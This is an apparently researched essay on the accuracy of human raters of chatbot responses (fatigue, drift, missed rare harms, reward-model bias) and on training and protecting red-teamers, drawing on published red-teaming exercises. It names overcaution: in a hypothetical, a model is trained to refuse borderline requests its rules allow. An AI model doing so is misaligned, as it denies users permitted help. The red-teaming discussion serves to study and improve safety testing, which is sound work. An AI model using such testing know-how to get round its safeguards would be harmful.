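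Experienced people may lose skill too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who looked for precancerous growths during colonoscopies, a job that, like rating, depends on noticing faults. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths, and in 22.4% of patients examined without the system afterwards. The researchers didn't randomly assign the doctors or patients, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

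Raters' unaided skill matters even if they will always have the assistant, because a rater reviewing a model's verdicts adds something only when the model is wrong, and then the rater has to judge without its help. Asking raters for a verdict before they see the critique would keep them in practice, and so would withholding the critique on a random share of items. Withholding it would also let a company measure each week how well its raters judge alone.

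## How accuracy changes with fatigue, breaks and time since training

A rater who does well on a qualifying test may do worse at the end of a long day or after two weeks away. Accuracy can change for at least four reasons, and more teaching would help mainly with forgetting:

| Cause | What gold-item scores would show | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Accuracy falls during the day and recovers by the next morning | Shorter sessions |
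| Forgetting | Accuracy is lower after days away | Calibration on return |
| The previous item | Errors depend on what the rater has just seen | A different random order for each rater |
| Shifting standards | Verdicts on borderline items change when the mix of items changes | A fixed mix of gold items |

### Tiredness within a day

The best study of rater fatigue is *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (2014), in which Ling, Mollaun and Xi compared 72 raters of the TOEFL speaking test. The raters worked four shift patterns, which differed in how long they scored each day and how long they went without a break. They scored about 14,000 recorded answers, including 5,446 gold items.

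Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive. The most accurate and consistent raters worked six-hour shifts in three two-hour sessions.

Splitting a shift into shorter sessions makes raters stop sooner and gives them more breaks, so the study can't show which of these helped. It also can't separate tiredness from boredom. Two hours may not be the ideal length, since the researchers tried only four patterns, and the right length probably depends on the task. The GDPval experts took more than an hour over each comparison, so a two-hour session would cover only one or two.

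Results from smaller studies are mixed on whether tiredness affects scoring. In *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020) had four experienced teachers score and comment on 28 essays of similar quality in one three-hour session. Two teachers read the essays in reverse order, so a difference in quality between the early and late essays is unlikely to explain the results. The teachers gave higher scores to the last 12 essays they read than to the first 16, and commented less often. But the essays had no agreed correct scores, so it is unclear whether the later scores were more or less accurate. Mahshanian and Shahnazari also describe a study by Drave in which three raters marked essays on a screen for four hours. The raters reported fatigue, but their scores showed no sign of it. Neither study had enough raters to settle the question.

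### Forgetting between sessions

Raters can also forget how to apply a rubric. Finn, Arslan and Walsh (2020), in *Applying Cognitive Theory to the Human Essay Rating Process*, studied essay raters for the TOEFL and the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. The more days had passed since a rater's last session, the less accurately the rater scored both calibration essays and gold items mixed into the work. An earlier study of the GRE, *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* (Finn, Wendler and colleagues, 2018), also found lower accuracy on gold items after a gap. Calibration may therefore not fully restore what raters have forgotten.

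The researchers did not randomly assign the gaps in scoring, so forgetting may not be the whole explanation. For example, a rater with a demanding second job might score less often and also pay less attention.

Raters who work most days probably don't need to calibrate every morning. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, found that the influence of calibration lasted through at least three days of scoring. A company could save time by calibrating raters after a gap in their work instead of every day.

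AI contractors may find it harder than essay raters to stay accurate after a break, because they often move between projects. Someone who spends two weeks applying another company's rubric might come back less accurate than someone who spends two weeks on holiday, since it is easy to mix up two sets of rules.

### The effect of the previous item

An adequate response can look poor right after an excellent one. People may also expect a run of similar cases to end, which is known as the gambler's fallacy. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) attributed some decisions by asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires to this fallacy. A rater who has just passed ten harmless responses might likewise flag the next one because a harmful response seems due.

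Earlier items can also change what a rater looks for. Mahshanian and Shahnazari cite a suggestion that raters who read several essays full of grammatical errors then pay more attention to grammar. Such effects may last beyond the next item. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of decisions about pictures of skin lesions, reports that the frequency of disease and the feedback in one block had persistent effects on later decisions.

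A company can't stop raters from remembering the last item, which can affect how they score the next one. If all raters see the items in the same order, they may all be too harsh on the same response, and a majority vote will repeat the error. Giving each rater a different random order should mostly cancel out these errors. Preference pairs are probably affected less than single scores, because the rater always has another response to compare with.

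### When bad cases become rare

A rater's standard can also shift over hundreds of items. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. In one proposal, participants would be given a plant that causes itching and told that it relieves itching. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical using earlier ratings from other people.

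The share of unethical proposals stayed at a third for half the students and fell from a third to about 4% for the others. The students who saw fewer unethical proposals became more likely to reject ambiguous ones, while the other group's standard stayed the same. In other experiments, people started calling purple dots blue when blue dots became rare, and neutral faces threatening when threatening faces became rare.

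In the experiments with dots, the shift persisted even when people knew that blue dots would become rarer, and when the researchers told them to be consistent and paid them for it. Levari and colleagues didn't test these remedies on the ethics task. The shift can also be small, as it was in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, a later study of how people decide which symptoms count as illness.

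A similar shift among AI raters could hide progress. Suppose a batch of 1,000 responses contains 300 harmful ones and 200 borderline ones. Raters flag every harmful response and 20% of the borderline ones, for a total of 340 flags. After an update, only 50 responses are harmful and 200 are still borderline, but raters now flag 60% of the borderline ones, for a total of 170 flags. Harmful responses have fallen by 83%, but flags by only half. The company might then train the model to refuse borderline requests that its rules allow.

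Repetition can make people more lenient too. Mahshanian and Shahnazari mention research in which some ungrammatical sentences came to sound acceptable to people who had judged them many times. Raters might get used to a model's stock phrases in the same way.

### Why people miss rare harms

Research on visual search usually finds that people miss more targets, such as weapons in scanned luggage or tumours in medical images, when targets are rare. This is the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer has raised miss rates from 10% to 30 or 40% in some experiments.

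Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one (g = 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not clearly change. The true increase in this threshold may be smaller, because small studies reported larger increases and the researchers had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. If the same happens to raters who look for harmful responses, lowering their threshold would help more than teaching them to recognise harm.

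Feedback may explain why the two lines of research disagree. The bar for flagging an item rose more when people learned after every item whether they were right. Someone who repeatedly hears "correct, nothing there" learns to expect that nothing is there, while people without feedback may wonder whether they are missing something. In sorting tasks like those of Levari and colleagues, withholding feedback made people flag more and giving it made them flag less. In several tasks closer to real searches, withholding feedback only removed the tendency to miss things.

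Experience may also matter. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were less ready to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices were more ready to, but the statistical evidence for this difference was fairly weak.

Feedback may work mainly by telling people how common the targets are. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. The students got no feedback during the main task, but they knew the share of cancerous cells before each block. They still missed more of the cancerous cells when these were rare, and missed 51% of them when they made up 10% of the cells. Telling raters that hardly any responses are harmful might therefore cause more misses.

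Pooling ratings by majority vote made the problem slightly worse, because voting helps only if each rater is right more often than wrong. If three raters each catch 40% of harmful responses and err independently, a majority vote catches about 35%.

Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 people on a medical labelling app. A third of the images were gold items with immediate feedback, and the researchers varied how many of these showed cancerous cells. A fifth of the unlabelled images did. When a fifth of the gold items also showed cancerous cells, people missed roughly 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. When half of the gold items did, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

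The researchers also had some people give a probability instead of a yes or no. When a fifth of the gold items were cancerous, averaging nine people's probabilities produced fewer misses than counting nine votes. Epping and colleagues then used the gold items to correct the probabilities, with this formula:

ln(new odds) = α × ln(old odds) + β

ln is the natural logarithm, and the odds are the probability that a cell is cancerous divided by the probability that it isn't. The gold items determine α and β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.1, an average of 35% becomes about 62%, so the image now counts as cancerous.

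Correcting each person separately made the results worse, with individuals missing about 60% of the cancerous cells. Correcting the group's average as well cut its misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. A likely reason is that a plain average ignores the extra evidence that comes from agreement. When only a fifth of cells are cancerous, an unsure person should give a low probability, but several people leaning the same way are stronger evidence than any one of them.

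The errors also carried over to models. When the labels were yes-or-no and a fifth of the gold items were cancerous, the group's labels missed 28% of cancerous cells, and models trained on them missed 24%. A company that looks for rare harms could make half of its gold items harmful without changing the rest of the work. It should expect more false alarms and test the method on text first, because this evidence comes from images.

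### Workers who stay accurate for months

Some people's accuracy hardly changes over long periods. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, studied about nine million labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, collected over periods of up to nine months. They looked at workers who had completed at least 100 tasks:

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
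| Describing parts of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about an image | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Checkers also took about 25% less time per item as they gained experience. The descriptions and questions became slightly more repetitive, and a few workers ended up writing much the same sentences about almost every image. These sentences were still true, so the problem would not show up in accuracy scores.

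Accuracy here meant matching the majority of other workers, so it could miss a change in everyone's standard. But when new workers rechecked 15,000 items six months later, their majority verdicts matched the original ones 99.3% of the time. A large shared shift therefore looks unlikely on questions this simple, though standards have more room to shift when raters judge long arguments.

Dropout can also hide a decline in raters' accuracy. Suppose 100 raters start at 85% accuracy, and a month later half of them have fallen to 75%. If everyone stays, the average drops to 80%. If the 50 tired raters leave, it stays at 85%. Following the same people over time helps, but not if they leave before anyone measures the drop. In Hata's data, only about 5 to 25% of the workers on each type of task completed at least 100 tasks.

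In an experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues required some to get 96% of recent gold items right and others only 70%, and let only some see their score and the minimum. Neither difference reliably changed accuracy. But of the 267 workers who had a visible 96% minimum, 200 stopped once their score fell below it. The strict minimum seems to have removed weaker workers without making anyone more careful.

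Early accuracy was a useful guide to later accuracy. Among people who wrote at least 200 sets of questions, accuracy on the first five sets predicted accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points from guessing the overall average for everyone. Qualifying scores predicted much less in the large study of school tests.

Essay scoring can be stable too. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that rater drift changed students' final scores by less than one point, on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points. But raters had become harsher on some kinds of answer and more lenient on others, and such changes can cancel out in a total score. They wouldn't cancel out if a company trained a separate reward model for each criterion.

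### Breaks and changes of task

The best evidence that breaks help raters comes from the two-hour sessions in the study by Ling and colleagues. There is much less evidence on breaks of a few minutes. Crowd workers can usually stop when they like, which may be one reason Hata and colleagues found so little sign of fatigue. But their paper also cites research showing that people misjudge how much rest they need and sometimes do worse after a break. Scheduled breaks might therefore work better than letting raters choose when to rest.

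Breaks probably don't stop a rater's standard from shifting. The students on the mock ethics board could rest after every 24 proposals, but their standard still shifted.

Brief practice with common targets and feedback can help people search for rare targets. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, which Caruso and colleagues describe, people searched for rare targets without feedback but occasionally did a short block in which targets were common and they got feedback on every item. The short blocks made them more willing to report a target, and the effect lasted into the next long block. A company could insert ten minutes of practice with many harmful responses into a long session where few are harmful.

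Another idea is to assign work to the least tired annotators. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) tested a program that chose annotators by their mood, fatigue and past accuracy. The program reduced errors, but the annotators were simulated and the simulation assumed that fatigue lowers performance, so the thesis can't show how much a company would gain with real people.

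### How a rater's condition could bias a reward model

A tired rater who picks at random mostly adds noise. If fresh raters prefer one response 80% of the time and a fifth of all judgements are random, that response still wins 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50). The reward model learns a smaller gap between the two responses but still scores the preferred one higher.

Tired raters can bias the results if they fall back on a habit. Suppose fresh raters are evenly split between a long response and a short one, but tired raters always pick the long one. If a fifth of the judgements come from tired raters, the long response wins 60% of the time, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't change that.

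Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suspect that raters under sustained strain, especially from distressing material, come to prefer responses that comfort the user immediately and validate feelings unconditionally.

In one of their illustrations, strain affects a fifth of judgements and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of response in those judgements. A response of that kind that would otherwise win 50% of the time then wins 53%, which gives it a reward advantage of about 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry formula.

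Training the language model can then magnify the advantage. In an idealised case, it multiplies the odds of the favoured response over the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3. Real training won't follow the formula exactly.

Shared working conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the judgements of people in the same group have a correlation of 0.1, the workforce provides about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the bias harder to measure but doesn't change its average size.

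All these figures are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not study any raters, and their paper only proposes how to look for the bias. Their planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of an open model to test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. They acknowledge that it couldn't show whether raters caused any differences. A direct test would check whether raters' preference for comforting responses grows with their exposure to distressing material, which would require records that only companies hold.

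A company could run a simpler test by having raters judge comparable gold pairs at the start and end of their shifts. If late errors go equally in both directions, tiredness is mostly adding noise, but if they favour longer or more comforting responses, it is adding bias. Checking the reward model against more labels from the same tired raters would miss the bias, because those labels would share it.

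### What raters' own accounts can show

Some contractors' accounts, such as those from 凤凰网 and the Communications Workers of America, describe rushed onboarding and inadequate training, which could make these problems worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite reports of high workloads, low pay, insecure contracts and limited support. But they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from people who compare responses.

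Such accounts are good evidence that these conditions exist but weak evidence of how common they are, because people with a grievance have more reason to talk to a reporter and others may keep quiet to protect their jobs. The accounts also can't show how much accuracy falls, since people can feel tired without any visible change in their scores, as Drave's raters did.

Raters' comments can still help a company decide what to test. If raters say that a time limit leaves no time to check facts, the company can give a randomly chosen group more time and compare accuracy on responses with false claims. If they say that the guidelines keep changing, it can check whether the answers marked wrong would have been correct under the previous version. A rater who is still applying last week's rule needs clear notice of the change rather than a break. The company should also check its gold items, because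 some may still follow the old rule.

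## What is known about training red-teamers

A rater is given a response to judge, but a red-teamer has to write prompts from scratch to find faults in a model. There is no answer key, because red-teamers are needed to find faults the company doesn't already know about. The value of a discovery also depends on what other people have found. The second red-teamer to report a fault adds little, whereas two raters who give the same correct verdict have both done good work.

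Many red-teamers are new to the job. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, and more than half had under a year's experience. Yet no published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to different red-teaming courses. The best evidence comes from red-teaming exercises with recorded instructions and results, and from experiments on other kinds of creative work.

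### Measuring success

A company can count the distinct faults its red-teamers find per hour, the types of harm they cover, how severe the faults are, and the share of reports that a second person confirms. These measures can move in opposite directions. Here is an invented team that works for 40 hours under each of three sets of instructions:

| | Open instructions | Instructions with five finished attacks | Instructions to look for the worst harms |
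|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Share confirmed | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Distinct faults per hour | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Harm types covered, out of 10 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Severe faults | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The team does better in the first three rows with the instructions that include five finished attacks, but it covers fewer than half as many types of harm as with open instructions and finds half as many severe faults. The company has to decide which measures matter most before it compares courses, or it will be tempted to pick whichever measure makes the new course look good.

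Individual scores can also be misleading, because a course can raise all of them while reducing the number of distinct faults the team finds. Suppose ten red-teamers would each find eight faults without the course, with no overlap, for a total of 80. If they each find 20 after the course, but the same 20, the team's total is only 20.

The overlap between two teams' lists of faults gives a rough idea of how many faults remain unfound. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. Suppose one team finds 30 faults, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 20, or 60%. If it also found about 60% of all the faults, there are about 50 in total. The teams have found 38 between them, so about 12 remain.

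This estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both teams trained on the same examples, they might find 18 faults in common instead of 12. The estimated total would then fall to about 33, of which the teams would have found 32. The company might stop looking, even though the overlap rose only because the teams had searched in the same places.

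Even the share of confirmed reports depends on what counts as a fault. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging harm on identical model outputs. The choice of method changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked safer. People also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked three reviewers to judge attacks on Anthropic's early models. On a yes-or-no scale, agreement between the reviewers and the original red-teamers had a kappa of only 0.49. A course that merely made red-teamers more generous in judging their own attacks would therefore appear to raise their success rate.

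### How much red-teamers differ

In the same project, 324 crowd workers made 38,961 attacks, but about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the total. Those workers averaged about 620 attacks each, compared with about 28 for everyone else.

Some red-teamers completed more paid tasks per hour by reusing a fill-in-the-blank request and changing a word or two each time. Ganguli and colleagues considered these attacks low quality. A company that pays per attack is likely to get similar ones, even if it trains its red-teamers well.

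Some workers were much better than others at getting harmful responses. The researchers assigned workers to models at random, so easier targets probably don't explain the whole difference. But the workers had only brief, open-ended instructions and a list of possible topics, so the study can't show whether a course would have narrowed the gap. The workers as a group also missed some types of attack. None of them tried to misuse the models' ability to write code. The researchers found another type that worked but was missing from the workers' data, and more workers of the same kind might not have found it.

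Public exercises have mostly dealt with differences in skill by selecting people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 online exercise with the US standards agency NIST that was open to any adult living in the US. The organisers chose a team for a later in-person event from the 30 highest scorers among the 457 participants. The paper doesn't compare the scores of experienced and inexperienced people. Luck probably helped some of the 30 qualify, so even comparing their later scores with everyone else's would be weak evidence of what they had learned.

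One task in that exercise was to make a film and television guide reveal spoilers. A task like this would suit a first training session, because trainees could practise making a model break a rule without reading anything distressing.

### Telling people where to look

Red-teamers given open instructions may all explore the same familiar subjects. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tried to prevent this by giving 225 red-teamers different instructions for each conversation with a Google model. A program randomly filled in a template with the rule to break, how hard to push, and the kind of ordinary use to imitate, such as looking for information. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a demographic group. The red-teamers chose the topic themselves.

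The content of the 8,360 conversations largely followed the instructions. The most common themes were gender stereotypes and racial bias, followed by medicine. Attacks were also spread fairly evenly across demographic groups, except where the researchers couldn't recruit enough people.

It is less clear whether STAR broadened the search. Weidinger and colleagues say that their method improved coverage, but they also describe its coverage as similar to that of earlier exercises with more open instructions. Their counts support the second description. They sorted conversations from several exercises into 20 themes, and the four largest themes held about 66% of the STAR conversations, 62% of Anthropic's and 52% of those from an exercise at the hacker conference DEFCON. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the exercises used different people and models. The structured instructions seem to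 give a company control over where people search, which is valuable if it knows where the gaps are.

The study also found that people were not clearly better than outsiders at provoking a model into expressing prejudice against their own group. But when people judged finished conversations, members of the targeted group were more likely than outsiders to say that the model had broken the rule on hate speech (50% versus 41%). Personal experience may therefore help more with recognising this kind of harm than with provoking it.

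Weidinger and colleagues limited each task to five details because of the cognitive load on red-teamers. They warn that such detailed instructions may make it harder for experts to use their knowledge, and suggest offering the instructions as starting points. Their warning is close to what expertise reversal would predict, though they didn't test it.

The wording of instructions probably matters too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from one sentence to more than 500 words. They then adapted instructions from five exercises with human red-teamers into 45 versions and gave these to an AI attacker. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions explicitly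 defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't.

These results are a weak guide to training people. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions of harm may have triggered refusals, but a paid red-teamer is much less likely to refuse. The examples also came with particular templates, so the comparison is among five sets of instructions that differed in other ways too. A higher success rate also doesn't mean more distinct faults were found, since an attacker can often succeed by copying a working example.

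The effect of naming a specific harm varied by subject. The broadest instructions had the highest success rate for physical harm and loss of autonomy, while the most specific ones had the highest for psychological harm. A company that moves its red-teamers to a new subject may therefore need to change how specific their instructions are.

### Helping beginners to start

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website to help ordinary users find harmful bias in an image generator. After a ten-minute introduction, 45 university students used it for 40 minutes. They could open worked examples from a bank of 50, each with the prompts, the resulting images and an explanation of who might be harmed and why. The examples also encouraged students to think of similar harms that could affect them or people they cared about.

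Students took more than 12 minutes on average to submit their first report, and several said the examples helped them get started. Those who looked at more examples also submitted more reports for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77). But the study had no group without examples, and keen students may both read more examples and find more faults.

The rate of reports per prompt is also a problematic measure, because a high rate could mean that a student was good at finding faults or that the student had hardly searched. A student who slightly changes a prompt known to produce biased images will probably get biased images again. Deng and colleagues found that students who viewed many examples often submitted variations on them. One student looked at an example comparing professional and unprofessional hairstyles, then immediately reported on professional and unprofessional headshots.

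Another feature showed the results of two prompts side by side, which helped students notice problems without telling them where to look. Of the 164 reports, 74% compared prompts this way. A student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Red-teamers who test text models could do the same by changing one detail of a question and comparing the answers.

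The website also showed which subjects other students had neglected. Twelve of the 45 said this encouraged them to try less explored subjects, but race and gender still made up 69% of the labels for affected groups. *Going PLACES* (2026), an exercise on image generators in the Global South, used monthly feedback for a similar purpose. Its organisers shared sample prompts and a list of the most frequent terms, which could at least help a team notice when it is repeating itself. Several of the listed terms were variations on the same idea.

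Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, tried to give beginners examples without steering them. They asked 20 South Koreans who had attended less prestigious regional universities to find prejudice in chatbots against people from such universities. Participants had 20 minutes of training and then 45 minutes for the task, with optional templates whose examples dealt with unrelated subjects.

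Most participants struggled until their first success and then improved quickly. Participants rated 52 of their 82 attacks as successful. Most kept the templates open throughout, but said that examples about their own subject would have helped more. Such examples might have helped them get started, but they are also the kind participants would have been most likely to copy.

Changing the subject of the examples didn't stop people from relying on the same approach. Seventeen of the 20 participants used one approach from the hint card, and one of them used it in five of eight attacks, changing little except the characters and setting. It may simply have been a good approach, since it worked about 70% of the time, but a team that relies on it will miss faults that only other approaches reveal.

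### Copying the examples

The main argument against showing red-teamers worked examples is that people copy them even when they shouldn't. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineering students design problems, such as inventing a cheap coffee cup that wouldn't spill. Some students saw a flawed sample design, which for the cup included a straw and a mouthpiece, although the instructions ruled out both. Students who saw the sample were more likely to include these features than those who didn't, but the two groups produced about the same number of designs. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation, and found signs of it among professional engineers too.

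People may copy features of examples even when asked to be original. In 1993 Smith, Thomas Ward and Jay Schumacher had people invent creatures for another planet. Some people first saw examples that all had four legs, antennae and a tail. They gave their own creatures these features more often than people who saw no examples did, even when told to make the creatures as different from the examples as possible.

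A company that shows all its red-teamers the same five attacks involving medical advice risks getting hundreds of reports about medical advice. Reading an expert's solutions helped crowd workers with web searches, another open-ended task, but those questions had right answers, so it didn't matter if everyone searched the same way.

Fixation doesn't always make ideas worse. In 2015 Ut Na Sio, Kenneth Kotovsky and Jonathan Cagan published a meta-analysis of 43 design studies. When people saw examples, they copied from them and tried fewer kinds of solution, but their ideas tended to be more novel. A few unusual examples seemed to work best. One explanation is that people explored a narrower range of solutions in more depth. This would be useful for checking whether close variations of an attack still work after a company has fixed a fault, but less useful when first searching a new model for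 faults.

Showing red-teamers more varied examples may not broaden their search. The example bank in *WeAudit* covered many subjects, and the program favoured examples on subjects a student hadn't yet reported, but the reports still clustered around race and gender. Giving each person different examples might work better, because if ten red-teamers each fixate on a different example, the team still searches ten areas. The random instructions in *STAR* spread people across different areas in much the same way.

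A trainer could also show how an experienced red-teamer thinks without showing the finished prompt. The example might explain what made the red-teamer suspicious, which detail they changed next and when they gave up. The examples in *WeAudit* included both prompts and explanations. Some students used the explanations to think of harms to people like themselves, while others made small changes to the prompts. Leaving out the prompts would make such changes harder, but nobody has compared examples with and without prompts in red-teamer training.

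Pointing out the flaws in an example may keep trainees from copying them. In 2005 Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg found that people stopped copying the flaws of a sample design when the instructions described those flaws and said to avoid them. It isn't clear why this worked when Jansson and Smith's ban on straws did not. Still, a trainer could easily add a note such as "This red-teamer tested only English and gave up after one refusal."

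Experiments on timing only partly support another suggestion, which is to let people try alone before they see any examples. Chinmay Kulkarni, Steven Dow and Scott Klemmer had 81 people draw alien animals and showed them examples early, late or repeatedly. Early examples made the drawings more creative, and repeated examples made them more creative still. Late examples led people to copy but didn't make their drawings more creative.

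But Pao Siangliulue and colleagues found in 2015 that people had the most novel ideas when they could ask for examples. People who saw examples at regular intervals had fewer ideas than people who saw none. An unaided attempt may therefore work best if it is short and examples are available as soon as someone gets stuck.

Researchers haven't properly tested whether it helps red-teamers to try a task unaided before they see examples. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 practitioners worked unaided for about ten minutes before trying two kinds of AI support, but all in the same order, so practice could explain any improvement. One clear advantage of a short unaided attempt is that it gives the company a record of each person's own ideas before the examples influence them.

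### Distress among red-teamers

Red-teamers have to think of harmful things to ask for as well as read the results. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that inventing these requests could cause a kind of distress that content moderators, who mostly review what others have written, don't face. They cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a character in virtual reality. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed signs of stress, though less when they communicated with her only by text.

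Interviews support the idea that the active role matters. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed models, and interviewed 22. They found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers used language. But only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red-teaming, so the study can't show how common such reactions are.

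Kim and colleagues found that distress rose by about 1.1 standard deviations from before to after their 45-minute task, and that participants became less confident about how other people valued their group. The researchers had screened out seven applicants whose answers suggested a risk of trauma, but still recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants. Without a comparison group, they couldn't separate the effect of the insults from that of a long and demanding task. Self-esteem didn't clearly change. Some participants felt empowered by protecting others like them, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time.

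The crowd workers in Ganguli's project, on the other hand, mostly enjoyed the work and reported few negative emotions. They could choose subjects they felt comfortable with, while Kim's participants had to provoke insults about people like themselves. This might explain much of the contrast, but the projects also used different models and questions. Crowd workers who hate a task can also leave, so surveys of those who stay tend to overstate how pleasant it is.

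Figures from content moderation vary even more. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) found moderate to severe distress in just over a quarter of moderators at an international company. They say this mostly replicates earlier results, so 93.1% is probably not typical.

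### Protecting them

The best tests of protective measures come from content moderation, and the results are better for images than for text. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies in which blurring images or removing their colour improved moderators' mood without making them less accurate. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), blurring part of an image reduced distress by about 26% on average, and 103 of 107 people could still tell what the image showed. A filter that made images look like paintings was less reliable, and sometimes made them more disturbing.

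Park and colleagues tried something similar with text. They had 80 people moderate 100 comments on an invented news site. Some saw the original comments, while others saw versions that hid the target of the abuse, softened the language or did both. The changes didn't improve people's mood or reduce their fatigue, although many said in interviews that they felt protected. Accuracy was about 75 to 80% in every group.

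People who saw the modified comments also rated them as less hateful. This would be a drawback for red-teamers, who often have to report how severe a fault is. A company could avoid it by hiding or softening a response at first, then showing the original before the red-teamer rates it. But the red-teamer would still have had to think of the request.

Prepared prompts might give red-teamers a rest from inventing harmful requests. One red-teamer whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed liked using a list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have come up with them personally. But someone who works through a list isn't searching for anything new, so prepared prompts are better suited to rechecking known faults. A company could alternate this work with open searches.

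Ordinary breaks may also help, but the evidence on what to do in them is mixed. Park and colleagues mention a study in which pleasant videos during breaks reduced negative emotions among people who labelled videos of car accidents. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) compared breaks with pictures of baby animals, pictures of landscapes or no pictures during 45 minutes of simulated moderation. According to Park and colleagues, the pictures had no benefit.

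Support from other people looks more promising, though nobody has tested it in a trial with red-teamers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes a survey that found less distress among moderators who talked to colleagues and among those with access to mental health services. Using the services wasn't clearly linked to lower distress, but the people who used them may have been more distressed to begin with. Many moderators avoid these services, sometimes because they fear traumatising the therapist.

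Warnings and the right to refuse a subject are common precautions. *Going PLACES* warned participants about distressing images during the in-person sessions and let them drop out at any time without consequences. This right is worth less to a contractor who loses a day's pay by using it. Some of Zhang's interviewees wanted clearer warnings before they took the job, and one suggested asking new workers what they were comfortable with and offering them other work. A company that does this should check which subjects everyone has refused, because those will go untested.

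## An onboarding programme built on the evidence, and a trial to test it

Nobody seems to have tested a complete onboarding course for people who compare chatbot responses, so a company that wants one has to build it from parts. The evidence for some parts is much better than for others. The programme in this table is for raters who mark preference pairs of short, everyday responses, and its numbers are only illustrative:

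| Stage | What the trainee does | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diagnostic test | Answers 20 questions on the subject and 20 on the guidelines | 30 minutes | Inferred |
| 2. Worked pairs | Studies 6 judged pairs and says which criterion decided each | 15 minutes | Tested on similar raters |
| 3. Explained errors | Reads 4 mistaken judgements and what was wrong with them | 10 minutes | Inferred |
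| 4. Completion tasks | Fills in the missing steps on about 4 to 12 pairs | 10 to 25 minutes | Inferred |
| 5. Unaided practice | Judges 20 mixed pairs, with feedback after each | 40 minutes | Tested on AI raters (small gains) and similar raters |
| 6. Qualifying test | Judges 40 gold pairs the next day, without feedback | 80 minutes | Tested on similar raters |
| 7. Hidden gold items | Meets one gold pair in every 20 during normal work | Ongoing | Tested on similar raters |
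| 8. Recalibration | Judges 10 gold pairs, with feedback, after a week or more away | 20 minutes | Tested on similar raters |

"AI raters" here means people who judged AI output or gave preference labels, and "similar raters" means people who scored essays or speech or did other crowd work. "Inferred" means the choice rests on theory or on lessons in subjects such as algebra.

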